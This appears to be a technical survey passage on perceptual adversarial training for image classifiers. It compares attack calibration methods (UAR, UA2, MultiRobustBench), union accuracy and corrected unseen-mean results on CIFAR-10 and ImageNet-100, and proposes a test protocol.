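Visibility is a sensible common measure of attack strength for a defence against changes that people can't see. But the attacks are only roughly matched, because each had just three bounds to choose from and people noticed ReColorAdv much more often than the others. The images in the study also came from attacks on classifiers trained to resist those attacks. An attack on a different classifier would produce different images, which might be easier or harder to notice at the same bound.

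There was no such study for CIFAR-10, and Laidlaw and colleagues used bounds from earlier papers: 8/255 for L∞, 1 for L2, and the original settings for StAdv and ReColorAdv. Reusing these bounds makes the results comparable with older ones. But the bounds come from separate lines of research, and the PAT experiments don't show that attacks at these bounds are equally visible or equally difficult.

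### How a single bound can mislead

Kang and colleagues show the risk of testing an attack at only one bound. They used a ResNet-50 trained on L2 changes of up to 9600, with pixel values from 0 to 255, and attacked it with Elastic, their version of StAdv, at a range of bounds. The network seemed to resist Elastic well at small bounds, but at large bounds its accuracy fell far enough to show that L2 training hadn't made it robust to displaced pixels.

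A test at one small bound would have suggested that L2 robustness carries over to Elastic, because small displacements do little harm to any adversarially trained network. L2 robustness fails to carry over at larger bounds, although the task is still possible there. Networks trained on Elastic itself reached 75.6% accuracy at a bound of 4 pixels and 57.0% at 8.

### Calibrating by difficulty: adversarial training accuracy and UAR

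Kang and colleagues therefore test each attack at six bounds, chosen by how hard the attack is to defend against. They measure this difficulty by adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. For an attack $A$ and a bound ε, $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon)$ is the best accuracy that any network trained on $A$ achieves under $A$ at ε. The training bound can differ from ε, because training on larger or smaller changes sometimes works better. The network is always a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 and a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10.

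They choose the six bounds in three steps.

1. *Find the range.* The smallest bound is the largest one at which a network trained on the attack does almost as well as an ordinary network on unaltered images. On ImageNet-100 this means within 3 points of 87%. The largest bound is the first one that either pushes the trained network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
2. *Measure ATA across the range.* They double the bound repeatedly from the smallest to the largest, train a network at each value and calculate ATA at each value.
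3. *Match a reference.* The L∞ attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels has ATAs of 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9. For every other attack, they pick the six bounds whose ATAs are closest to these, adding up the six absolute differences.

For example, the Gabor attack covers an image with patterns of fine stripes. Doubling its bound from 6.25 up to 3200 gives ten candidates. There are 210 ways to choose six of them, and the selection uses the set that matches best.

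| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ bound | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| L∞ ATA | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 |
| Gabor bound | 6.25 | 12.5 | 25 | 400 | 800 | 1600 |
| Gabor ATA | 84.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 14.6 |

The differences add up to 13.5 points. Including 50, 100 and 200 would put half the test's runs in a range where difficulty changes slowly, so the selection skips them.

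The match is much worse for Fog, an attack that adds simulated fog. At Fog's largest bound, the best trained network still had 64.7% accuracy, compared with 12.9% at the largest L∞ bound. The range of bounds for Fog probably ended early because the images became confusing to people before they became hard for a trained network.

The score for one attack is its Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR). It compares the accuracy of a model $M$ with what training on the attack itself can achieve:

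$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}.$$

The six Gabor ATAs add up to 369.1. A model with accuracies of 80, 75, 70, 30, 15 and 5 has a total of 275, so its UAR is 74.5. A score of 100 means the model's total equals that of the best networks trained on the attack, and a better defence could score above 100.

Dividing one sum by the other keeps the score stable. At the largest JPEG bound, ATA is only 1.1%, so if the formula averaged six separate ratios, a model with 2.2% accuracy there would get 200 for that bound. However, dividing the sums also means that the largest bounds have little effect on the score. A model that gets every image wrong at the largest Gabor bound loses at most 4 points, so UAR should be read together with the six accuracies behind it.

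The mean UAR averages the scores for six attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. This leaves L2 and L∞ for training. The table shows Kang and colleagues' results on ImageNet-100.

| Training | Bound | Clean accuracy | UAR for L∞ | Mean UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞ | 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞ | 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞ | 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
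| L2 | 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| L2 | 1200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2 | 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2 | 4800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

The best L2-trained model reached a mean UAR of 50.7, and the best L∞-trained model reached 42.3. Part of this gap reflects the L∞-trained model's lower clean accuracy, but L2 training with a bound of 1200 beats L∞ training with a bound of 8 on both clean accuracy and mean UAR. At smaller bounds, the two perform about equally well. Raising the L∞ training bound from 4 to 32 improved the score against L∞ attacks but lowered the mean UAR by more than 10 points, a drop that testing only against L∞ attacks would not have shown. Training on both L∞ and L2 changes took twice the computation and reached a mean UAR of only 50.9.

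A tester can't generally match attacks on both visibility and difficulty. The medium bounds in the PAT experiments on ImageNet-100 were chosen for similar visibility, but their ATAs are 76.2 for L∞, 72.6 for L2 and 83.2 for JPEG, so they are not equally difficult. To make JPEG as difficult as L∞ at 4 levels, its bound would have to be between 0.25 and 0.5, and people already noticed half of the changes at 0.25.

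By comparison, the inherited L∞ and L2 bounds on CIFAR-10 are about equally hard to defend against, at least for the small network and targeted attacks that Kang and colleagues used. L∞ at 8 levels has an ATA of 71.3. An L2 bound of 1 is 255 on the 0–255 scale, and interpolating between the ATAs measured at 160 (79.6) and 320 (67.3) gives about 71.

### The 2023 revision of ImageNet-UA

In October 2023, Kang and colleagues published a revision of the paper with a larger test suite, ImageNet-UA, and a simpler score. The suite has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them their own, and runs on the full ImageNet dataset. Each attack uses a function $A(x,\delta)$ to turn the original image $x$ and a list of adjustable numbers $\delta$ into an altered image. PGD searches for the most harmful $\delta$ within an L∞ or L2 bound. Eight of the attacks form the core of the test.

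| Attack | What it does to the image | What the attacker adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | Overlays rings like those in cut wood | The inputs to the wave pattern |
| Glitch | Greys the image and cuts it into horizontal bars | The shift of each colour channel in each bar |
| JPEG | Adds ripples and fine texture | The compressed coefficients |
| Gabor | Covers the image with striped noise | The positions and strengths of the stripes |
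| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons | Their colour and the brightness of their borders |
| Pixel | Makes the image look low in resolution | The degree of blurring in each block |
| Elastic | Bends the image | The displacements |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes | The brightness of each flake |

The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight core attacks. It no longer divides by ATA, and each attack has three bounds instead of six. The main results use the medium bound. According to *Position*, the smaller test keeps evaluation on ImageNet practical. But using only one bound per attack for the main results brings back some of the risk that the Elastic example showed, unless researchers also report results at the low and high bounds.

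A human study checked that people could still recognise the content of images at the medium level. The changes did not have to be invisible, and many are easy to see. UA2 therefore tests PAT partly on changes that its threat model was not meant to include.

The table gives some of the main results in percent. The L∞ column uses a bound of 4/255.

| Network | Adversarial training | Clean | L∞ | UA2 |
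|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | L∞, 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| ViT-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

L2 training again beats L∞ training on the same network. More surprisingly, large modern networks do well without any adversarial training. DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, has the highest score. ConvNeXt-V2-large scores 19.2% even though the L∞ attack always succeeds against it, so L∞ robustness isn't necessary for a fairly high UA2.

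Models with similar average scores can have very different weaknesses. DINOv2 and the L∞-trained ViT-base are less than 2 points apart on UA2, but DINOv2 was much more accurate under Kaleidoscope (46.2% vs. 8.1%) and much less accurate under JPEG (14.3% vs. 52.6%).

Kang and colleagues also tested PAT, using ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset. PAT scored 26.2%, 3.6 points above the best Lp-trained network at 22.6%. This lead is smaller than in PAT's own experiments, probably because several core attacks cover parts of the image with visible patterns. Adding variation regularization, which discourages the network's features from changing under attack, raised PAT's score to 29.5%. On CIFAR-10, combining L∞ training with the data-augmentation method PixMix raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and improved clean accuracy.

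### A test protocol for a PAT classifier on CIFAR-10

The following protocol tests a PAT-self ResNet-50. It keeps the sound settings from Laidlaw and colleagues and adds checks for the problems above.

1. *Training attack.* Train with Fast-LPA at a self-bounded ε of 0.5, using ten rounds. Also train an L2 baseline with the same architecture, and choose its bound so that its clean accuracy is close to PAT's. Otherwise, a difference in robustness may just reflect a different trade-off with clean accuracy.

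2. *Tuning.* Choose ε and the stopping point without looking at the attacks in the final test. Kang and colleagues reserve their eleven non-core attacks, which include Fog, partly for this purpose.

3. *Held-out attacks and bounds.* Use the attacks in the table below. The first four are those of the PAT paper. The bounds for JPEG and Elastic come from the CIFAR-10 calibration by Kang and colleagues, where their ATAs of 69.7 and 72.1 are close to the 71.3 of L∞ at 8 levels. Repeat each test at half and double the bound.

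| Attack | Bound | Unit | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, AutoAttack | 8 | Brightness levels out of 255 | AutoAttack's own |
| L2, AutoAttack | 1 | Pixel values from 0 to 1 | AutoAttack's own |
| StAdv | As set in *perceptual-advex* | The package's unit of displacement | 200 |
| ReColorAdv | 0.06 | Scaled CIELUV coordinates | 200 |
| JPEG | 0.5 | Probably quantisation steps | 200 |
| Elastic | 0.5 | Pixels | 200 |
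| PPGD and LPA | 0.5 | LPIPS with the CIFAR-10 AlexNet | 40 |

4. *Iterations.* Run the number of rounds in the table, then double it on a random sample of images to check that accuracy has stopped falling. Kang and colleagues found only minor differences between 50 and 200 rounds for their attacks on ImageNet-100, but that comparison didn't include StAdv, ReColorAdv, PPGD or LPA.

5. *Restarts.* Laidlaw and colleagues don't report any restarts. Run each attack from five random starting points and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Later runs only need to attack the images that are still classified correctly. If 46% of images withstand the first StAdv run, the second run takes less than half as long.

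6. *Adaptive check.* An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. PAT changes only the network's weights, so there is no extra processing step for the attacker to get around, and the main concern is a weak search within the LPIPS bound. Run LPA with AlexNet distances and with the classifier's own distances, using both projection methods, and save every successful image from every round. On a few hundred images, also run a general solver such as PyGRANSO. Finally, attack a second PAT network trained from a different random start and try the resulting images on the first one. If they fool it where the direct attacks failed, its gradients are probably misleading the attacker.

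7. *Scoring.* Record the outcome of every attack on every image. Report the accuracy under each attack, the union accuracy over the held-out attacks, and the union accuracy with the AlexNet-bounded LPA included. Use the self-bounded results only to look for failures in this network, not to rank it against others.

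## How well perceptual adversarial training resists unseen attacks

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, PAT networks withstand a mixed set of unseen attacks far more often than networks trained on L2 or L∞ changes. Most of this advantage comes from one attack, StAdv. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest score also misclassifies more than a quarter of unaltered images.

### Union accuracy and the unseen mean

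Laidlaw and colleagues sum up a network's robustness in two numbers. Suppose a tester runs every attack in a set $\mathcal{A}$ on $n$ test images. Let $c_A(i)$ be 1 if the classifier still labels image $i$ correctly after attack $A$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{Union accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}c_A(i),\qquad \text{Unseen mean}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{A\in\mathcal{U}}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_A(i)\Big),$$

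where $\mathcal{U}$ contains the attacks that the classifier didn't train on. An image counts towards union accuracy only if it withstands every attack, so union accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under the most damaging attack. In the unseen mean, a good score on one attack can make up for a failure on another.

For example, one classifier might keep 80% accuracy under L∞ changes and 0% under StAdv, while another keeps 40% under each and classifies the same images correctly both times. Both have a mean accuracy of 40%. The second also has a union accuracy of 40%, but the first has a union accuracy of 0% because an attacker who can try both attacks will always fool it.

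### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy in percent. Union accuracy covers the L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks but not LPA, which has an AlexNet bound of 0.5.

| Training | Clean | Union | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColor | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8 | 1.0 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| TRADES, L∞ | 84.9 | 4.6 | 52.5 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 60.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 4.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 0.3 |
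| All four, random | 85.2 | 0.7 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 1.2 | 46.9 | 0.1 |
| All four, average | 86.8 | 14.7 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 1.1 |
| All four, maximum | 84.0 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 1.1 |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.1 | 21.2 | 36.8 | 43.4 | 28.4 | 63.1 | 9.1 |
| PAT-self | 82.4 | 21.9 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 2.1 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 71.6 | 27.8 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 9.8 |

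PAT-AlexNet has the highest union accuracy, 27.8%, compared with 4.0% for L2 training and 1.0% for L∞ training. However, it is much less accurate than the L∞-trained network on unaltered images (71.6% against 86.8%) and under L∞ changes (28.7% against 49.0%). PAT-self loses less accuracy on unaltered images, scoring 82.4%, and its union accuracy is 21.9%.

StAdv limits the union accuracy of the networks trained on L∞ or L2 changes alone. The L2-trained network's union accuracy can't exceed 7.8%, its accuracy under StAdv, however well it resists the other three attacks. The L∞ attack limits PAT-AlexNet. About 97% of the images it classifies correctly under that attack are also classified correctly under the other three (27.8 out of 28.7). If the attacks succeeded on unrelated sets of images, its union accuracy would be only about 4%, the product of the four accuracies. PAT-AlexNet therefore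 resists the different attacks on mostly the same images, and a much higher union accuracy would require better L∞ robustness.

### Results on ImageNet-100

On ImageNet-100, union accuracy also covers the JPEG attack, and the bounds are the medium ones from the human study.

| Training | Clean | Union | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColor | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 0.5 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
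| L2 | 75.3 | 12.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 0.5 |
| All five, random | 78.6 | 0.9 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 0.2 |
| PAT-self | 72.6 | 32.5 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 2.4 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 75.7 | 25.5 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 1.6 |

PAT-self has the highest union accuracy, 32.5%, more than two and a half times the 12.3% of L2 training. Its clean accuracy is 2.7 points lower than that of the L2-trained network.

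The comparison between PAT-AlexNet and L2 training is the strongest evidence for PAT in either table. On this dataset, the two networks' accuracies differ by less than one point on unaltered images and under the L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks. But PAT-AlexNet is 16 points better under StAdv, which displaces pixels, and 10 points better under ReColorAdv, which changes colours. It also has twice the union accuracy. People noticed the ReColorAdv changes in 42% of pairs at this bound, so the StAdv result is more relevant to changes that people can't see.

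LPA still fools every network in both tables on at least 90% of images. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the network with the highest accuracy under LPA on each dataset also has the highest union accuracy, and they suggest using LPA as a proxy for robustness to many kinds of attack. The proxy is less reliable for ranking the other networks. On CIFAR-10, manifold regularisation has 9.1% accuracy under LPA, PAT-self has 2.1% and training on the maximum loss has 1.1%, yet their union accuracies are all between 21% and 22%.

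### Training on several attacks at once

A defender who expects several attacks can train on all of them. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, which differ in how each training step uses the attacks. Suppose that for one picture of a cat, the training loss is 0.5 after the L∞ attack, 0.4 after L2, 2.0 after StAdv and 0.3 after ReColorAdv.

- *Random.* The defender picks one attack for the step and runs only that one. If it is L2, the network learns from a loss of 0.4, and this step does nothing about StAdv.
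- *Average.* The defender runs all four attacks and trains on the mean loss, 0.8. StAdv counts for a quarter of the mean, although it is by far the most damaging attack on this picture.
- *Maximum.* The defender runs all four and trains only on the highest loss, 2.0. The whole update goes towards resisting StAdv on this picture.

Training on the maximum loss matches union accuracy most closely, since both depend on the worst attack for each image. It reached 21.4% union accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.7% for training on the average loss. The averages of the four separate accuracies are almost the same, at 40.0% and 41.2%. Using the maximum instead of the average lowered accuracy by 14 points under L∞ and 9 under L2, but raised it by 20 under StAdv, where it had been weak.

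Random selection worked badly. The CIFAR-10 network had 1.2% accuracy under StAdv although it had trained on StAdv, and the ImageNet-100 network had 1.4%. This is probably because each update trains against only one attack and can undo what the network learned from another. Random selection was the only multi-attack method that Laidlaw and colleagues could feasibly run on ImageNet-100, because the other two multiply the training time by the number of attacks. The ImageNet-100 results therefore don't show whether PAT would beat the better multi-attack methods.

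On CIFAR-10, PAT trained in about a quarter of the time that the average and maximum methods needed, but it beat them in union accuracy only at lower clean accuracy. PAT-self and maximum training were practically tied, with union accuracies of 21.9% and 21.4% and clean accuracies of 82.4% and 84.0%. PAT-AlexNet's union accuracy was 6.4 points higher than that of maximum training, but its clean accuracy was 12.4 points lower.

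Laidlaw and colleagues report that at least one PAT network on each dataset beats adversarial training on both clean and union accuracy, which is true when the adversarial training uses a single attack. On CIFAR-10, however, every PAT variant with more than 83% clean accuracy does worse on both measures than average training, which has 86.8% clean accuracy and 14.7% union accuracy. The best of these variants, trained without the increase in λ, reaches 85.1% and 8.1%, respectively. A defender who knows the four attacks in advance and needs high clean accuracy would do better to train on them directly. PAT's advantage is that it reaches similar union accuracy without training on them.

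The comparison also doesn't show how much of PAT's success comes from the size of the changes it trains on. The multi-attack networks appear to have trained at the same bounds used in the test, while Fast-LPA can produce changes that are in some respects much larger than those of a typical test attack. Maximum training with doubled bounds would be a fairer comparison, but the published tables don't include it.

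### A defence without adversarial examples

Manifold regularisation, which Jin and Rinard proposed in 2020, reaches 21.2% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 without generating any adversarial examples during training. In *MultiRobustBench*, a benchmark for defences against several attacks, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) describe it as ordinary training with two extra penalties. The first penalises the network when random changes to an image switch its units on or off. The second penalises a high Lipschitz constant, the limit on how far the output can move for a given L2 change to the input.

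Manifold regularisation and PAT-AlexNet have almost the same clean accuracy, 72.1% and 71.6%, so the two are easy to compare. Manifold regularisation is 8 percentage points more accurate under L∞ attacks and 10 points more accurate under L2 attacks, but 36 points less accurate under StAdv. PAT-AlexNet has the higher union accuracy because, even under the attack it resists least, it correctly classifies most of the images it protects from the other attacks.

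The method's results seem to depend heavily on its settings. RobustBench lists a network from a March 2020 paper titled *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, probably an early version of the same work, with 90.8% clean accuracy but only 1.35% under L∞ changes of 8/255. The version in the PAT comparison had 36.8% accuracy at that bound. That version is also the only network in the comparison that PPGD reduced to a lower accuracy than LPA did, 8.7% against 9.1%. LPA is normally much stronger, so this network's gradients may have made it less effective.

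### Correcting the unseen mean

The published unseen means on CIFAR-10 are 48.5% for PAT-AlexNet and 25.3% for L2 training, so PAT appears to be almost twice as robust to unseen attacks. But, as on ImageNet-100, the two figures average different sets of attacks. PAT-AlexNet's is the mean of its accuracies under L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv. The L2-trained network has accuracies of 39.5%, 7.8% and 53.5% under the three of these that it didn't train on, and their mean is 33.6%. The published 25.3% comes out only if LPA, with an accuracy of 0.3%, is included as a fourth attack:

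$$\frac{39.5+7.8+53.5+0.3}{4}=25.3.$$

The baselines' means include LPA, which is consistent with the definition because LPA is unseen for them. PAT's mean leaves LPA out because PAT trains on a close variant of it. The baselines' means therefore include an extra score near zero.

The next table averages the published accuracies over only the attacks that neither network trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues do not report these averages, which are calculated from the two results tables.

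| Dataset and PAT network | Attacks in the mean | PAT | L2 training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PAT-AlexNet | L∞, StAdv, ReColor | 53.6 | 33.6 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PAT-AlexNet | L∞, ReColor | 48.1 | 46.5 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet-100, PAT-self | L∞, JPEG, StAdv, ReColor | 48.6 | 39.2 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet-100, PAT-self | L∞, JPEG, ReColor | 47.7 | 44.6 | 3.1 |

The gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 23 points to 20, and PAT's mean is 1.6 times that of L2 training rather than nearly double. Including LPA for both networks instead would narrow the gap to about 17 points, with means of 42.6% for PAT and 25.3% for L2 training.

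Removing StAdv has a much larger effect, cutting PAT's lead to only 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on ImageNet-100. StAdv is a legitimate test, and robustness to it is useful, but the tables contain few attacks, and the claim that PAT generalises to unseen attacks better than L2 training depends mainly on StAdv. On CIFAR-10, PAT's gain of 14 points under ReColorAdv is mostly offset by a loss of 11 points under L∞. On ImageNet-100, PAT also gains 14 points under ReColorAdv and loses only 1 under L∞ and 4 under JPEG, but its lead averaged across the three attacks is still small.

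The correction also raises the average for manifold regularisation. It is 42.9% on the four attacks in PAT's own mean, not the published 36.2%, so the method trails PAT-self by about 3 points instead of 9.

### Why robustness carries over

One of the explanations Laidlaw and colleagues offer for PAT's results is based on which images are vulnerable to each attack. On ImageNet-100, nearly all the images vulnerable to L2 changes or StAdv were also vulnerable to LPA, but the images vulnerable to L2 changes only partly overlapped with those vulnerable to StAdv. The partial overlap fits the results, since a network that learns to resist L2 changes can still fail on many images under StAdv.

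The overlap with LPA is weak evidence that LPIPS-bounded training covers the other attacks. Under LPA, every network in the ImageNet-100 table has at most 2.4% accuracy, so each misclassifies at least 97.6% of the test images. A set that large would contain almost all the images vulnerable to any other attack, even one that had nothing in common with LPA.

A second explanation is that one moderate LPIPS bound can cover all five test attacks, because their LPIPS distances are similar. If this is right, a PAT network should be about equally robust to each attack. On ImageNet-100 it nearly is, with PAT-self's accuracies under the five attacks ranging from 37.7% to 53.0%. That is a spread of 15 points, compared with 34 for L2 training and 52 for L∞ training.

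The explanation also predicts that a larger L2 training bound can't replace PAT. Kang and colleagues' UAR results give this some indirect support, since doubling their L2 training bound from 2400 to 4800 lowered clean accuracy without raising the mean UAR.

On CIFAR-10 the prediction holds less well. PAT-AlexNet's accuracies range from 28.7% to 67.5%, and PAT-self's from 30.2% to 71.0%. The CIFAR-10 bounds come from earlier papers, not from a study of visibility, so some attacks may be stronger than others. Attacks can also change an image in different ways at the same LPIPS distance. Fast-LPA still has to find training images that resemble ones with displaced pixels or shifted colours closely enough for the network to learn from them.

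Doubling the training bounds helps separate the effect of the size of the training changes from the effect of their variety. With the original bounds, PAT outperformed the networks trained on StAdv and ReColorAdv, even when each was tested against the attack it was trained on. With doubled bounds, those networks outperformed PAT, with 76.1% accuracy against 64.5% under StAdv and 81.2% against 71.0% under ReColorAdv.

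Training on larger changes did very little to help networks resist other attacks. The network trained on doubled StAdv changes had 0.2% accuracy under L∞, 0.5% under L2 and 13.9% under ReColorAdv. The one trained on doubled ReColorAdv changes had 12.5% under L∞, 8.6% under L2 and 0.3% under StAdv. Neither had a union accuracy above 0.2%. The size of the changes therefore explains how PAT can beat a network on the attack that network was trained on, but not why PAT resists all four attacks at once. The variety of changes within the LPIPS bound remains the best explanation for that.

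### Common corruptions

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the networks on common corruptions, using CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-100-C, a 100-class subset of ImageNet-C. Both contain 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. For each type, the score compares how much a network's error rises with how much AlexNet's error rises:

$$\text{Relative CE}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_s-E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_s-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

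Here $E_s$ is the network's error at severity $s$. The mean over all 15 types is the relative mCE, and lower is better.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.59 | 0.55 |
| L∞ | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| L2 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| PAT-self | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 0.49 | 0.39 |

PAT scores slightly better overall than Lp training on both datasets. L2 training does better on CIFAR-10 noise, scoring 0.16 against PAT's 0.22 (lower is better), as expected, since random noise resembles the changes in an L2 ball. On ImageNet-100 weather effects, ordinary training beats both PAT networks with a score of 0.56.

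The measure favours networks that start with more errors. If one network's error rises from 10% to 25% and another's rises from 28% to 38%, the second gets the better score but makes more mistakes on the corrupted images. PAT-AlexNet starts from a 28.4% error on CIFAR-10, so its low score doesn't mean it classifies corrupted images more accurately than the other networks.

### MultiRobustBench: more attacks and more strengths

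Dai and colleagues tested a PAT-AlexNet network on a much larger set of CIFAR-10 attacks. They evaluated 16 defended networks under 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. The types are L1, L2, L∞, StAdv, ReColorAdv, Elastic, two versions of the JPEG attack and LPIPS-bounded changes. For the last type, the network has to classify an image correctly under both PPGD and LPA.

They argue that union and mean accuracy are biased by how hard each attack is. If one attack is so strong that even the best network can only guess, no network can have a union accuracy above about 10% on CIFAR-10's ten classes, however good it is elsewhere. Their competitiveness ratio corrects for this:

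$$\mathrm{CR}(f,A)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(f,A)}{\mathrm{Acc}^*(A)}.$$

Here $A$ is one attack at one strength, and $\mathrm{Acc}^*(A)$ is the average accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks trained directly on it. If a defence keeps 30% accuracy where the reference networks keep 60%, its ratio is 50. One score is the defence's average ratio over all 180 attacks and the unaltered images, and the other is its lowest ratio. UAR also divides by the accuracy that direct training achieves, but it sums the accuracies over all strengths before dividing.

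PAT came sixth on the average score. The best defence, by Madaan and colleagues, scored 67.8, with 88.9% clean accuracy. It trains on L1, L2 and L∞ changes, picks one attack at random for each image, and penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean, noisy and attacked copies. A network trained on L2 changes with a million extra synthetic images came second with 65.4. Both used a wide ResNet and extra data, while the PAT network was a ResNet-50 without extra data, so the ranking doesn't compare the training methods alone.

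A version of PAT with variation regularisation had the highest worst-case score, 3.30, followed by PAT itself at 3.04 and manifold regularisation at 2.47. These three also had the lowest clean accuracies of all 16 networks. Since a reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, a ratio of 3.04 means that at least one attack reduced PAT's accuracy to about 3% or less. Dai and colleagues conclude that every defence they tested does worse than random guessing in the worst case.

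The strongest versions of some attacks are probably visible, so the worst-case score is a limited measure of robustness to imperceptible changes. The L∞ strengths go up to about 0.1, or 25 brightness levels, more than three times the usual bound of 8. PAT also has an advantage on the LPIPS-bounded attacks, because it trained with a bound of 1.0 and their bounds stop at 0.5. Dai and colleagues ran StAdv and ReColorAdv for only 20 rounds, compared with 200 in the PAT experiments, so the measured accuracy under those two attacks may be too high for all the networks.

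Attacks that move pixels were the hardest for the 16 defences as a group. PAT had the best average ratio under StAdv, 50.4, which agrees with its original results. But an L∞-trained network with extra data had the best average ratio under Elastic, only 38.5. Both attacks displace pixels smoothly, so PAT's lead under StAdv evidently doesn't extend to every attack of this kind.

In further experiments with PAT at a training bound of 0.5, Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for up to 200 epochs. As training went on, its average ratio generally rose, but its worst-case ratio fell because it became worse under Elastic. Adding Elastic changes to the training hardly altered this trend. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had better ratios than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, although larger networks tended to do better in the worst case under StAdv and ReColorAdv. The ResNet-50 used in the PAT paper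 may therefore not be the best choice for a broad set of attacks.

As of December 2025, the MultiRobustBench website still ranked defences only on CIFAR-10, using the same nine attacks at 20 strengths, with separate rankings for average and worst-case performance. PAT's sixth and second places are from the 2023 comparison.

### PAT's 2021 scores and current L∞ robustness

The L∞ results in the PAT paper have since been surpassed. Its L∞-trained ResNet-50 had 49.0% accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 49.25% that RobustBench lists for a ResNet-50 from 2019. When Croce and colleagues published the 2021 version of their RobustBench benchmark, the best known result was 66.56%. In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench had 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images, compared with 28.7% and 71.6% for PAT-AlexNet.

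Much of the progress came from larger networks and more data. The leading network is a very wide ResNet trained with 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. The best of the small, 18-layer networks scores 58.5% and was trained with 100 million synthetic images. The L∞ ranking doesn't test StAdv or ReColorAdv, so these scores don't directly measure robustness to either attack.

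Dai and colleagues added a million synthetic images to the training of a PAT ResNet-18, and its average competitiveness ratio rose to 69.1. The best network on their leaderboard scored 67.8, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because this experiment used weaker L2 and L∞ attacks. The worst-case ratio hardly changed. The network did better under the Lp, JPEG and LPIPS-bounded attacks but significantly worse under StAdv and ReColorAdv, the two attacks on which PAT's advantage over Lp training had been largest.
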